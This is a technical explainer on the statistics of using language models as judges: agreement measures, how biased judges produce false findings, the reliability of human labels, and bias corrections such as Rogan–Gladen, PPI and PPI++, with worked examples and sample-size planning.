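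B is also better at telling similar models apart without any correction. If two models have violation rates of 20% and 30%, and each gives 1,000 answers, A would show a difference of 2.25 points with a standard error of 1.22, and B a difference of 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.97. B's difference is smaller, but it is 2.1 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.8 for A. A low J is a good reason to reject a judge that merely gives the majority label. When two judges have similar values of J, ρ² on the models being compared is the better guide for choosing between them.

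### High agreement can make false findings more likely

Many researchers report a high κ or ICC and then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's raw scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice with a biased judge and groups whose human scores don't differ. At the usual threshold, a sound test should falsely report a difference 5% of the time. On 1-to-5 ratings, false positives were most common where weighted kappa or the ICC was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers often describe as "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to 5% only above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher κ did reduce the false positive rate, but it was still about 37% for a judge with a κ of 0.81.

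The reason is that noise in a judge's scores makes small shifts harder to detect. Suppose that two models give equally good answers, but the judge scores one of them 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings, a comparison of 200 answers from each model would find a significant difference about 27% of the time. With the same bias but a correlation of 0.96, it would find one about 82% of the time. The noisier judge would also miss real differences, so it is no safer to use.

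With yes-or-no verdicts, by contrast, fewer mistakes also lower the maximum possible bias. If the labels are evenly split, a κ of 0.81 means 90.5% agreement, so the bias can't exceed 9.5 points. A bias that large is still more than enough to produce a false finding in a large sample.

The exact rates depend on the biases and sample sizes that Arawjo simulated, so we can't use them to estimate how many published findings are wrong. In the same simulations, the rate for unbiased judges stayed at 5% at every level of agreement.

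Arawjo also describes an invented study that uses real essays and real judges. Four groups of students have written 860 essays on four topics, and a researcher wants to know whether quality differs by topic. Six models from six providers grade every essay, and the researcher averages their scores. Two people then grade 30 randomly chosen essays per topic without knowing the topic. Weighted kappa between the judges and the people is 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial agreement".

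In a standard test on the judges' scores, the difference between topics is significant (p = 0.0002), as are the differences within three of the six pairs of topics. But scores from trained raters, who graded all 860 essays, show no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had rated essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 points too low. These errors are small on a five-point scale, but across hundreds of essays they were enough to make the topics appear significantly different. When Arawjo used the 120 human grades to correct the test, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

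Arawjo picked these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that careful validation can fail, but not that it usually does. Drawing a different 30 essays per topic would not have helped. Over 300 draws, the median kappa was 0.63, and the uncorrected finding stayed the same because it doesn't use the human grades.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a synthetic example from Arawjo, a new prompt makes a model's writing better but shorter, and the judge is biased toward longer writing. The judge's ICC with human ratings is 0.83, yet its scores show no gain from the new prompt, when the true gain is 1.5 points out of 25.

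### Whose labels count?

All these measures treat the human label as the truth, but how far people agree with one another varies widely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.97, so any large gap between judge and humans there is due to the judge. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the reliability of a single rater was only 0.49 to 0.55. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot, reports a κ of 0.17 between humans. Its judge agreed with the expert about as well as another person did, but that is weak evidence of accuracy when people agree so poorly. Two leading models agreed with each other at a κ of 0.60, so an evaluator who checked one model against another would have thought the judge much more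 reliable than a comparison with people suggests.

Unreliable labels limit how strongly any judge's scores can correlate with them. Each label can be modeled as a view the raters share plus noise specific to the individual rater. The *reliability* R is the share of the labels' variance that comes from the shared view. A perfect judge's scores would match the shared view exactly, but nothing in the answer could help it predict the noise. Its correlation with the labels, ρ, would therefore be √R, so the maximum ρ² is R.

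Averaging several raters raises the ceiling. If each rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has reliability kR/(1 + (k − 1)R), so averaging three raters with a reliability of 0.5 each gives a reliability of 0.75. For yes-or-no labels, the evaluator also has to choose between averaging the labels and taking a majority vote. If 70% of people would accept a disputed answer, the average label is 0.7 but the majority label is 1, so this choice can change a model's true score.

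High reliability doesn't show that raters measure the right thing, however. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average:

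| Quality rated | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge's ρ² ranges from 0.19 to 0.37 against the experts but never exceeds 0.006 against the crowdworkers, so it could save an evaluator some expert labels but almost no crowd labels. The experts predicted the crowd ratings no better than the judge did, and larger judges didn't close the gap, so a weak judge doesn't explain the difference.

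Noise in the crowd ratings doesn't explain the judge's low correlation with them either. For coherence, the crowd panel's reliability was 0.83, slightly above the experts' 0.79, so the highest correlation a judge could reach with the panel's ratings was about 0.91. Dividing the judge's correlation of 0.030 by 0.91, the standard adjustment for noisy labels, raises it only to 0.033.

The crowdworkers' agreement had little to do with which system wrote the summary. The system explained about 1% of the variation in their ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd ratings, perhaps because the crowdworkers were responding to how interesting or readable the story was. Reliability measures only how consistent their ratings were, whatever the reason. A benchmark based on those ratings could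 hardly separate the 16 systems, even with perfectly reliable labels and a perfect judge.

This comparison doesn't prove that the experts were right, and the two panels also worked differently. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. On a standard index of agreement, the experts were at 0.41 in the first round, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second.

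SummEval is also a single dataset, but Narayanan had little choice. Of 13 collections of human ratings that researchers use to validate judges, it was the only one that allowed this comparison for individual answers. Most of the others lack two identifiable groups of raters who graded the same answers, or release only combined labels, so nobody can check whether the judge's ρ² would change with a different panel.

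## How can human labels correct a judge's bias?

Once evaluators have decided whose labels to trust, they can use the calibration set to see how the judge errs. Three common corrections adjust the judge's average by different amounts. Adjusting it too strongly can make the score less precise than ignoring the judge would.

Suppose that the judge in the running example has scored a very large number of answers and accepted 66% of them. People then label 200 of these answers, drawn at random:

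| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans mark correct | 114 | 12 | 126 |
| Humans mark incorrect | 26 | 48 | 74 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Like most samples, the calibration set is slightly unrepresentative. It has 63% correct answers instead of 60%, and the judge accepted 35% of its wrong answers instead of 30%. The evaluator can't see either deviation, but can see that the judge accepted 70% of the answers in the calibration set and 66% of all answers. Below, H is the human average in the calibration set (0.63), C is the judge's average there (0.70), and p̂ is the judge's average over all N answers (0.66). A hat marks an estimate from data.

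### Inverting the error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the oldest correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. These errors make the share of positive tests differ from the share of sick people, and a judge's similar errors make a judged score differ from the true score.

The judged score is p = Jθ + (1 − q0). Solving for θ gives

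θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J.

With the true error rates, the formula turns 0.66 back into exactly 0.60. But the evaluator has to estimate those rates from the calibration set, which gives a sensitivity of 114/126 = 0.905, a specificity of 48/74 = 0.649, and a J of 0.553. Putting these values into the formula gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*, which here is 0.56.

The method assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled answers as on the rest, but the share of correct answers can differ between the two groups. Because the method divides by an estimate, the corrected score has a small bias of its own, about −0.2 points in the running example with 200 labels. Lee and colleagues analysed a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the calibration set. They found that the corrected score is less biased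 than the raw one once the number of labels, m, exceeds roughly 2q/(2q − 1)², which is 9 labels for q = 0.7 and 110 for q = 0.55.

### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced in *Science* in 2023, skips the error rates. The judge's average error on the labelled answers is C − H = 0.07, so the evaluator subtracts that from the judge's overall average:

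PPI estimate = p̂ − (C − H) = 0.66 − 0.07 = 0.59.

This estimate is unbiased for any N and m, and it works for any numerical rating as well as yes-or-no verdicts. It requires the judge's average error to be the same on labelled and unlabelled answers. Randomly selecting which answers to label guarantees this, apart from chance variation.

PPI always applies the judge's full average error, even if the judge is so noisy that its average says little. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, pointed out that intervals from PPI can then be wider than intervals from the human labels alone. Their fix was to add a weight λ:

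PPI++ estimate = H + λ(p̂ − C).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human average. Any weight the evaluator fixes in advance affects only the variance. The estimate stays unbiased because p̂ and C have the same average, p, and so cancel.

To find the best weight, let N grow without limit. Then p̂ settles at p, and the only randomness left is in the calibration set. The estimate varies as much as H − λC does, so its variance is

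[θ(1 − θ) − 2λθ(1 − θ)J + λ²p(1 − p)] / m.

The first term is the variance of the human labels. The second is the saving from their covariance with the judge's verdicts, θ(1 − θ)J, and the third is the noise that the verdicts add. As a function of λ this is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

λ* = θ(1 − θ)J / (p(1 − p)) = 0.144 / 0.2244 ≈ 0.64.

At that weight the variance is (1 − ρ²)θ(1 − θ)/m, which is exactly the minimum that Dorner and colleagues proved for unbiased corrections.

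For yes-or-no verdicts, λ* equals the chance that an accepted answer is correct minus the chance that a rejected one is. In the calibration set, 114 of 140 accepted answers (0.814) and 12 of 60 rejected answers (0.200) are correct, so the estimated weight is 0.614 and the PPI++ estimate is 0.63 − 0.614 × 0.04 ≈ 0.61. Estimating the weight from the same labels adds a little error, which becomes negligible in large samples.

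### Why Rogan–Gladen overshoots

Rogan–Gladen looks like a different kind of method, but it is also a weighted correction. The estimated error rates reproduce the calibration table exactly, so applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the judge's average in that table returns the human average: H = (C + q̂0 − 1)/Ĵ. Subtracting this from the formula for all the answers gives

Rogan–Gladen estimate = H + (p̂ − C)/Ĵ.

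Its weight is therefore 1/Ĵ, which is more than 1 for any useful but imperfect judge. In the sample it is 1.81, almost three times the weight that PPI++ uses.

The weights differ because the methods make different assumptions about why the judge's average is 70% on the labelled answers but 66% overall. The labelled answers may be better than average, or the judge may, by chance, have been more lenient on them than usual. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the whole gap comes from better answers. If the judge's average moves by 0.55 points for each point of true score, a 4-point gap means the labelled answers are about 7 points better than average, so the method lowers the human average by that amount. PPI++ allows for both explanations and lowers it by 2.5 points.

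Putting λ = 1/J into the variance formula gives the limiting variance of Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues write it in terms of the error rates:

[(1 − θ)q0(1 − q0) + θq1(1 − q1)] / (mJ²).

The J² in the denominator makes the method fragile. If J falls from 0.6 to 0.2, dividing by J² alone multiplies the variance by nine. The PPI++ weight can be written as ρ²/J, and it goes to zero as the judge becomes uninformative, which leaves the human average. This table shows the standard errors for a true score of 0.60 with 200 random labels and unlimited judged answers:

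| Estimate | Weight | Running example (J = 0.6) | Both rates 0.60 (J = 0.2) | Both rates 0.95 (J = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J | 0.044 | 0.173 | 0.017 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| PPI++ | ρ²/J | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.015 |

The choice of method hardly matters when the judge is very accurate. With the judge in the running example, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than using the human labels alone. With the weak judge, Rogan–Gladen's 95% interval would cover about two thirds of the scale.

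The parabola shows when each method improves on the human labels alone. It is symmetric around λ*, and the human average is the point at λ = 0, so a correction helps only if its weight is below 2λ*. PPI helps when λ* is above one half. Rogan–Gladen helps when 1/J is less than 2ρ²/J, which means ρ² must be above one half. In large samples, PPI++ helps whenever ρ² is above zero.

The raw score can be closer to the truth than a corrected one. Fiedler notes that epidemiologists have known this about Rogan–Gladen since 2003. In the running example, the raw score is off by 6 points. With fewer than about 106 labels, Rogan–Gladen's typical error is larger than that, while PPI++ needs only about 41 labels to do better than the raw score. However, the evaluator doesn't know the bias in advance.

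Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the weighting on simulated averages, with 10,000 predictions at three levels of noise. PPI++ behaved like PPI when there was little noise and like the human average when there was a lot. It clearly beat both in the middle case, where the noise had the same variance as the true values. The formula above shows that PPI and the human average have equal variance in that case when N is large, and that a weight of one half halves this variance.

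### How the methods compare in tests

Chen and colleagues compared these methods in January 2026 using the theory of *efficient* estimators, which have the smallest variance that any well-behaved method can achieve in large samples. Their efficient estimator replaces each of the judge's verdicts with the human score that the verdict predicts. In the running example, an accepted answer counts as 0.818 and a rejected one as 0.176, the shares of such answers that people would mark correct. The evaluator averages these values across all answers, then uses the calibration set to correct any remaining error.

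With yes-or-no verdicts, there are only two values to predict, and a straight line can pass through any two points. PPI++ fits such a line, so it matches the efficient estimator in large samples. So does *maximum likelihood*, which finds the combination of true score, sensitivity and specificity that makes the observed counts most probable. Chen and colleagues also proved that PPI has a lower limiting variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. This proof applies to random calibration sets and does not compare PPI with the human labels alone. In the table, PPI does not beat the human labels alone for the weak judge.

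Their simulations used 2,000 answers, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. True scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and sensitivity and specificity were 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. For each combination, they generated 1,000 datasets and computed 90% intervals. All the corrected intervals contained the true score about 90% of the time, though Rogan–Gladen's often exceeded that rate because they were too wide. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When both were 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

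The large-sample formulas predict a ratio of 1/ρ for that judge, which is 5 at a true score of 0.5 and about 8 at 0.1 or 0.9. Small samples probably account for the rest. A calibration set of 20 labels may contain only a few correct answers, so the estimate of J can easily be close to zero, and dividing by it produces a very wide interval.

Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena on Claude Opus 4 against three rivals: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. There were 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same comparisons, and 10% of the votes served as the calibration set. J was low, with estimates between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits of the votes, the 90% intervals did as follows:

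| Method | How often the interval contained the human win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | from 0% to nearly always | not comparable |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | about 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers most of the range from 0 to 1 is useless, even though it always contains the right answer. But this comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to average the human labels and ignore the judge. For 41 to 49 votes split almost evenly, that average's standard 90% interval is only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. This is unsurprising because with a J of 0.46 and a win rate near one half, ρ² is only about 0.2, and even the best weight would shorten the interval by only about 10%. The test shows that PPI++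 is much safer than Rogan–Gladen with a weak judge, but it doesn't show that a weak judge is worth using.

#### Ratings with more than two values

When a judge gives ratings, a straight line may no longer describe how the average human score changes with the judge's rating. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that rates answers from 1 to 3, with continuous human scores. If the average human score rises by the same amount from each rating to the next, PPI, PPI++ and the efficient estimator are equally precise. If it rises by much more between 2 and 3 than between 1 and 2, all three remain valid, but the evaluator gets narrower intervals by estimating the average human score separately for each rating.

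The Rogan–Gladen correction extends to more than two categories by replacing the two error rates with a table of the chance of each judge rating for each human rating. Lee and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated conference papers in six categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept", with 200 labelled examples. The simulated judge avoided extreme ratings and put 312 papers in "weak accept", where only 250 belonged. The correction lowered the count to 265, but the corrected count varied about five times as much between repetitions as the uncorrected one. A table with more categories would need more labels to estimate each entry.

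### When the labelled answers differ from the rest

Lee and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that there is still reason to use the older Rogan–Gladen method, because the results showing that PPI++ is at least as precise assume a calibration set that resembles the answers being scored. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often collect them once and reuse them as new batches of answers arrive. The labelled answers may then be better or worse than the new ones.

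Suppose that the judge's error rates stay the same but the true score is θ′ in the calibration set and θ in the new answers. The human average is then centred on θ′, and the judge's two averages differ by J(θ − θ′). An estimate with weight λ is centred on θ′ + λJ(θ − θ′), so its bias is

(1 − λJ)(θ′ − θ).

This is zero for every θ and θ′ only if λ = 1/J, the Rogan–Gladen weight. This large weight makes the method imprecise but also unaffected by this kind of shift.

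For example, suppose an evaluator calibrates the judge on an older model with a true score of 0.40, then scores a new model with a true score of 0.60. With plenty of labels, Rogan–Gladen gives 0.60. PPI gives 0.52 because the judge overrates the older model by 14 points but the new one by only 6. PPI++ gives 0.47 because it stays closer to the older model's average human score of 0.40. More labels from the older model would not reduce the errors in PPI and PPI++.

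Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation with the running example's judge. They held the true score of the test answers at 0.5 and varied the true score of the calibration answers from 0.25 to 0.75. Of the five estimates they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. They didn't include PPI++, but the formula shows it would be biased too.

The guarantee depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity being the same in both sets. Using the same judge and prompt doesn't ensure this. A stronger model may make subtler mistakes that the judge is more likely to accept, and longer answers may be harder to check. If specificity fell from 0.7 in the calibration set to 0.6 on the new answers, the judge would accept an extra 4% of all answers in the running example. Each method multiplies this increase by its weight, so PPI++ would overstate the true score by 2.6 points, PPI by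 4, and Rogan–Gladen by 6.7.

Fiedler found large differences of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where the correct answers are known. When Mistral Large judged two small models' answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The 95% interval for the first figure, −0.06 to 0.25, included zero, where the Rogan–Gladen formula has no solution. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 and 0.53 for the same two models. On maths questions, J was 0.40 and 0.52 for Mistral Large and 0.64 and 0.67 for Gemma 4 31B, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

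Rogan–Gladen is robust to a change in the share of correct answers, but it is the most sensitive of the three to a change in the judge's error rates. An evaluator can check for a change in error rates only by labeling some of the new answers, and if those are chosen at random, the labels are already enough to use PPI++. Fiedler recommends such checks before reusing one calibration set for several models. Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy when the cause of the change is known. For instance, if the judge's error rates differ between short and long answers, the evaluator can estimate them separately for each group, correct each group's score, and average the corrected scores.

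Rogan–Gladen makes most sense when new labels can't be collected and there is good reason to think the judge's error rates are stable. When people can label a random sample of the answers being scored, there is no shift to protect against, and PPI++ is the better choice.

### How to split the labels

Because Rogan–Gladen doesn't need a representative mix of correct and incorrect answers, the evaluator can choose the mix. If the calibration set has m1 correct and m0 incorrect answers, the limiting variance is

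[(1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J².

Correct answers help to estimate sensitivity, and incorrect ones help to estimate specificity. Sensitivity matters more for a strong model, because most of its answers are correct. It also makes sense to spend more labels on whichever rate is further from perfect. Lee and colleagues combine these two considerations in a rule for judges with few errors:

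m0/m1 ≈ (1/p̂ − 1) × √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1)).

In practice, the evaluator estimates the two error rates from a pilot set of, say, ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then uses the rule to divide the remaining labels.

For the running example, the ratio is 0.515 × √3 ≈ 0.89, so 200 labels would cover 94 incorrect and 106 correct answers. The standard error would be 0.043, the same as with an equal split and slightly below the 0.044 from a random draw. The rule makes more difference for a model with a true score of 0.90. It assigns 50 labels to incorrect answers and 150 to correct ones, which gives a standard error of 0.038, compared with 0.046 for an equal split.

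Simulations by Lee and colleagues show the same advantage over an equal split. But a random draw from the stronger model's answers would contain about 20 incorrect and 180 correct ones, and would also give a standard error of 0.038. A random draw already contains more of the answers that matter more, so the rule is mainly useful for keeping evaluators from mistakenly splitting the calibration set equally.

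Nobody knows which answers are correct until people have labelled them, so filling a quota of incorrect answers from a strong model could require many extra labels. The rule is easier to apply to an existing pool of labelled examples. Because a set with chosen proportions isn't a random sample, the average of its human labels doesn't estimate the true score, and the evaluator can't use the set for PPI or PPI++ without reweighting the answers.

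### The correction on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues' interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate accounts for uncertainty in the judged score and in both error rates. They also add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts so that the interval works better in small samples. Before applying it to real data, they tested it in the simulation where the naive intervals almost always missed the true score. With 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time at every true score.

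They then applied the correction to the Arena data, where GPT-4.1-mini's uncorrected win rates had been wrong for all six models. In each of 100 trials, they calibrated on a random 10% of the human votes and tested on the other 90%. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials.

The intervals were still wide, ranging from 0.18 for Vicuna-13B to 0.27 for LLaMA-13B, but they were much narrower than the Rogan–Gladen intervals in the other Arena test, probably because the contests were easier to judge. The six models' win rates ranged from 21% for LLaMA-13B to 85% for GPT-4, while Claude Opus 4 and its rivals in the other test were almost evenly matched. The correction also reduced the bias when Lee and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges.

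The Arena test splits one dataset at random, so its calibration and test answers are alike. It confirms that the correction removes bias, but it doesn't test the method's main advantage over PPI++, which is robustness when the two sets differ.

### When is the judge better than the labels alone?

Lee and colleagues derived the condition under which the Rogan–Gladen estimator, with unlimited judged answers, has a lower variance than the average of the m human labels. As m grows, their condition becomes that ρ² must be at least one half, which also follows from the parabola.

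If sensitivity and specificity both equal q and the true score is 0.5, the judged score is also 0.5, and ρ² equals J², or (2q − 1)². The condition is then

(2q − 1)² ≥ 1/2, so q ≥ 0.5 + 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.854.

A judge therefore has to be right more than 85% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers before this correction is worthwhile. The requirement is stricter when the true score is further from 0.5. If both rates are 0.9, the correction is worthwhile for true scores from about 0.17 to 0.83, and if both are 0.95, for scores from about 0.06 to 0.94. It is never worthwhile for the judge in the running example, because that judge's ρ² peaks at about 0.385.

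Real judges often fall short as well. Lee and colleagues measured the error rates of seven models (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, three versions of GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3 Flash) on Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. In their conference slides, none of the seven falls inside the favourable region, although the stronger ones come closer to it. Whether a judge meets the condition also depends on the task. On AlpacaEval, which has simpler instructions, GPT-4.1-mini met it when judging GPT-4's win rate.

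These results cover only one way of using the judge, and a judge outside the region can still improve the estimate if the evaluator uses PPI++, as in the running example. The seven Arena judges might have been useful with a smaller weight, but the gain would have been modest because, with ρ² below one half, PPI++ can reduce the standard error by at most 29%.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

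The standard errors above are large because 200 labels give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates. Outside knowledge of those rates could help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* examines the ideal case where the evaluator knows both rates exactly. Unlimited judged answers would then determine the true score exactly, because the only remaining randomness is in the judged score.

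If the assumed rates are wrong, however, the estimate is biased no matter how much data the evaluator collects. Suppose the evaluator assumes a specificity of 0.75 in the running example, when it is really 0.70. With unlimited judged answers, the estimate would settle at (0.66 − 0.25)/0.65 ≈ 0.63, which is 3 points too high.

A compromise is to use maximum likelihood while assuming only that each error rate lies within certain limits. These limits could come from experience with the judge on similar tasks. In the paper's experiments, they come from the human labels, as ranges that each have a 75% probability of containing the true rate. Tighter limits reduce the variance but are more likely to exclude the true rate. Using the same labels for the limits and the estimate seems to work, but the paper's theory doesn't cover it.

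The paper tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe responses from a chatbot. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Sorting the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group increased the reduction to as much as 30%. This suggests that evaluators have more to gain from finding out where a judge is reliable than from setting limits on its overall error rates.

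Some evaluators only need to know whether a model passes a threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) translates the threshold for the true score into one for the judged score. In the running example, certifying that the model's true score is above 0.55 would require a judged score above 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.63. The model's judged score of 0.66 would easily pass if the evaluator knew the error rates exactly and had unlimited judged answers. When the rates are estimated from 200 labels, the test has to add a margin of about 4.5 points to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model at 5%. This raises the required score to about 0.675, so the model fails.

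Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap", because only an oracle would know the error rates exactly. They found that their test also passes fewer good models than tests based on PPI, and they accept this because the evaluator learns from their test how the judge errs. In the running example, a PPI++ test with the same 200 labels would have a lower limit of 0.60 − 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.555 in a typical sample, so the model would narrowly pass.

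## How many judged answers and human labels does a precise estimate need?

The standard errors for PPI++ above assumed that the judge had scored an unlimited number of answers. With a finite N, the judge's own average is also uncertain. To see how much this matters, we can rearrange the PPI++ estimate, H + λ(p̂ − C), into the sum of two averages:

- the average of λ × verdict over all N judged answers, and
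- the average of (human label − λ × verdict) over the m labelled answers.

At the best weight, the first average has variance ρ²θ(1 − θ)/N and the second has variance (1 − ρ²)θ(1 − θ)/m. The labelled answers appear in both averages, but the best weight leaves the second quantity uncorrelated with the judge's verdicts, so the variances simply add:

variance = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − ρ²)/m + ρ²/N].

The formula splits the variation in human labels into a share that the judge can predict, ρ², and a share that it can't. Collecting more judge verdicts reduces the error from the predictable share, but only more human labels reduce the error from the rest. For yes-or-no verdicts, the formula also gives the variance of the efficient estimator that Chen and colleagues derived.

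In the running example, with 200 human labels, more judging has this effect:

| Judged answers (N) | Standard error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (all labelled) | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 400 | 3.1 points | 248 |
| 1,250 | 2.8 points | 296 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 points | 321 |
| Unlimited | 2.7 points | 325 |

At about 1,250 judged answers, the second term is a tenth of the first, so judging more answers adds little precision. At that point, 200 more human labels would cut the standard error to 2.1 points.

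With the best weight, extra verdicts never make the estimate less precise in large samples. Plain PPI can lose precision because it always gives the judge's average full weight, however few answers that average covers. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows this in an analysis of protein structures with more labelled than unlabelled data. PPI needed 869 labels to detect an effect, while the method using only labels needed 652.

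### What judge accuracy is worth

Human labels alone have a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m. Dividing this by the variance of the corrected estimate gives the *label multiplier*, the factor by which the judge makes the labels more valuable:

label multiplier = 1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)).

When N is much larger than m, this is close to 1/(1 − ρ²), or 1.63 in the running example. The next table gives the multiplier for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, with unlimited judged answers:

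| Sensitivity and specificity | ρ² at θ = 0.5 | Multiplier at θ = 0.5 | ρ² at θ = 0.9 | Multiplier at θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 25 | 0.90 | 9.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from the last few points of accuracy. At a true score of 0.5, improving a judge's accuracy from 80% to 90% almost doubles the multiplier, while improving it from 95% to 99% raises the multiplier almost fivefold. The multipliers are much lower for the stronger model. Dorner and colleagues prove that the multiplier can't exceed about two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades.

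An excellent judge also needs many more judged answers to reach its limit. With 200 human labels and 2,000 judged answers, at a true score of 0.5, the 99% accurate judge has a multiplier of 7.4, far below its limit of 25. The 80% accurate judge has a multiplier of 1.5, close to its limit of 1.6.

Arawjo checked the formula by simulating significance tests on 1,000 judged items. At a ρ² of 0.4, the corrected tests were on average as powerful as tests on 1.57 times as many human labels, and at 0.6 the factor was about 2.3. Arawjo therefore advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a Cohen's κ of about 0.6 for yes-or-no verdicts. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use, because the least favourable set-up at that level gave a factor of only 1.06.

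These thresholds are rules of thumb for when the gain is worth the extra work. The judge in the running example falls just short of the first threshold, yet it could replace up to 38% of the human labels. Even at a ρ² of 0.2, the large-sample multiplier is 1.25, which could save a lot of money if each label takes an expert an hour.

Adding a real judge's scores can also make an estimate less precise. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) tested a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with people labelling about 10% of the answers. Compared with using the human ratings alone, adding the judge's raw scores increased the effective sample size by 2% on one task and reduced it by 40% on another. The 95% intervals on the second task still contained the true value about 95% of the time, so they remained valid despite the lost precision.

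### Planning the sample sizes

An evaluator usually wants to know how many labels to collect before paying for any. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats this as a two-stage study, like those in medical research. In the first stage, the judge scores all N answers. In the second, people label a random subset. Kim starts from n*, the number of labels the study would need without a judge, and looks for combinations of m and N that give the same variance. Solving the two-term formula for m gives

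m = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n*/N).

In Kim's example, a study needs the precision of 200 human labels and the judge has a ρ² of 0.7. With 2,000 judged answers, 65 human labels are enough. An evaluator who has 100 labels needs 400 judged answers. The number of labels can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), where n* is the 200 labels needed without a judge, so the study needs at least 60 labels however many answers the judge scores.

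Judging more answers saves few human labels when the judge is weak. To match the precision of 100 human labels alone with a ρ² of 0.1, an estimate needs 95 human labels if 200 answers are judged and 92 if 400 are. With a ρ² of 0.8, the same doubling reduces the human labels needed from 33 to 25.

For a 95% interval that extends a distance d on either side of the estimate, n* is 1.96²θ(1 − θ)/d². With a true score of 0.60 and 10,000 judged answers, an evaluator would need roughly these numbers of human labels:

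| 95% interval | No judge | Running example's judge | Judge with both rates 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 370 | 230 | 75 |
| ±3 points | 1,020 | 660 | 220 |
| ±1 point | 9,200 | 8,800 | 7,000 |

The judges barely help in the last row because 10,000 answers are too few for that precision. Even if people labelled all of them, the interval would be ±0.96 points. With 100,000 judged answers, the number of labels needed would fall to about 5,900 for the first judge and 2,000 for the second.

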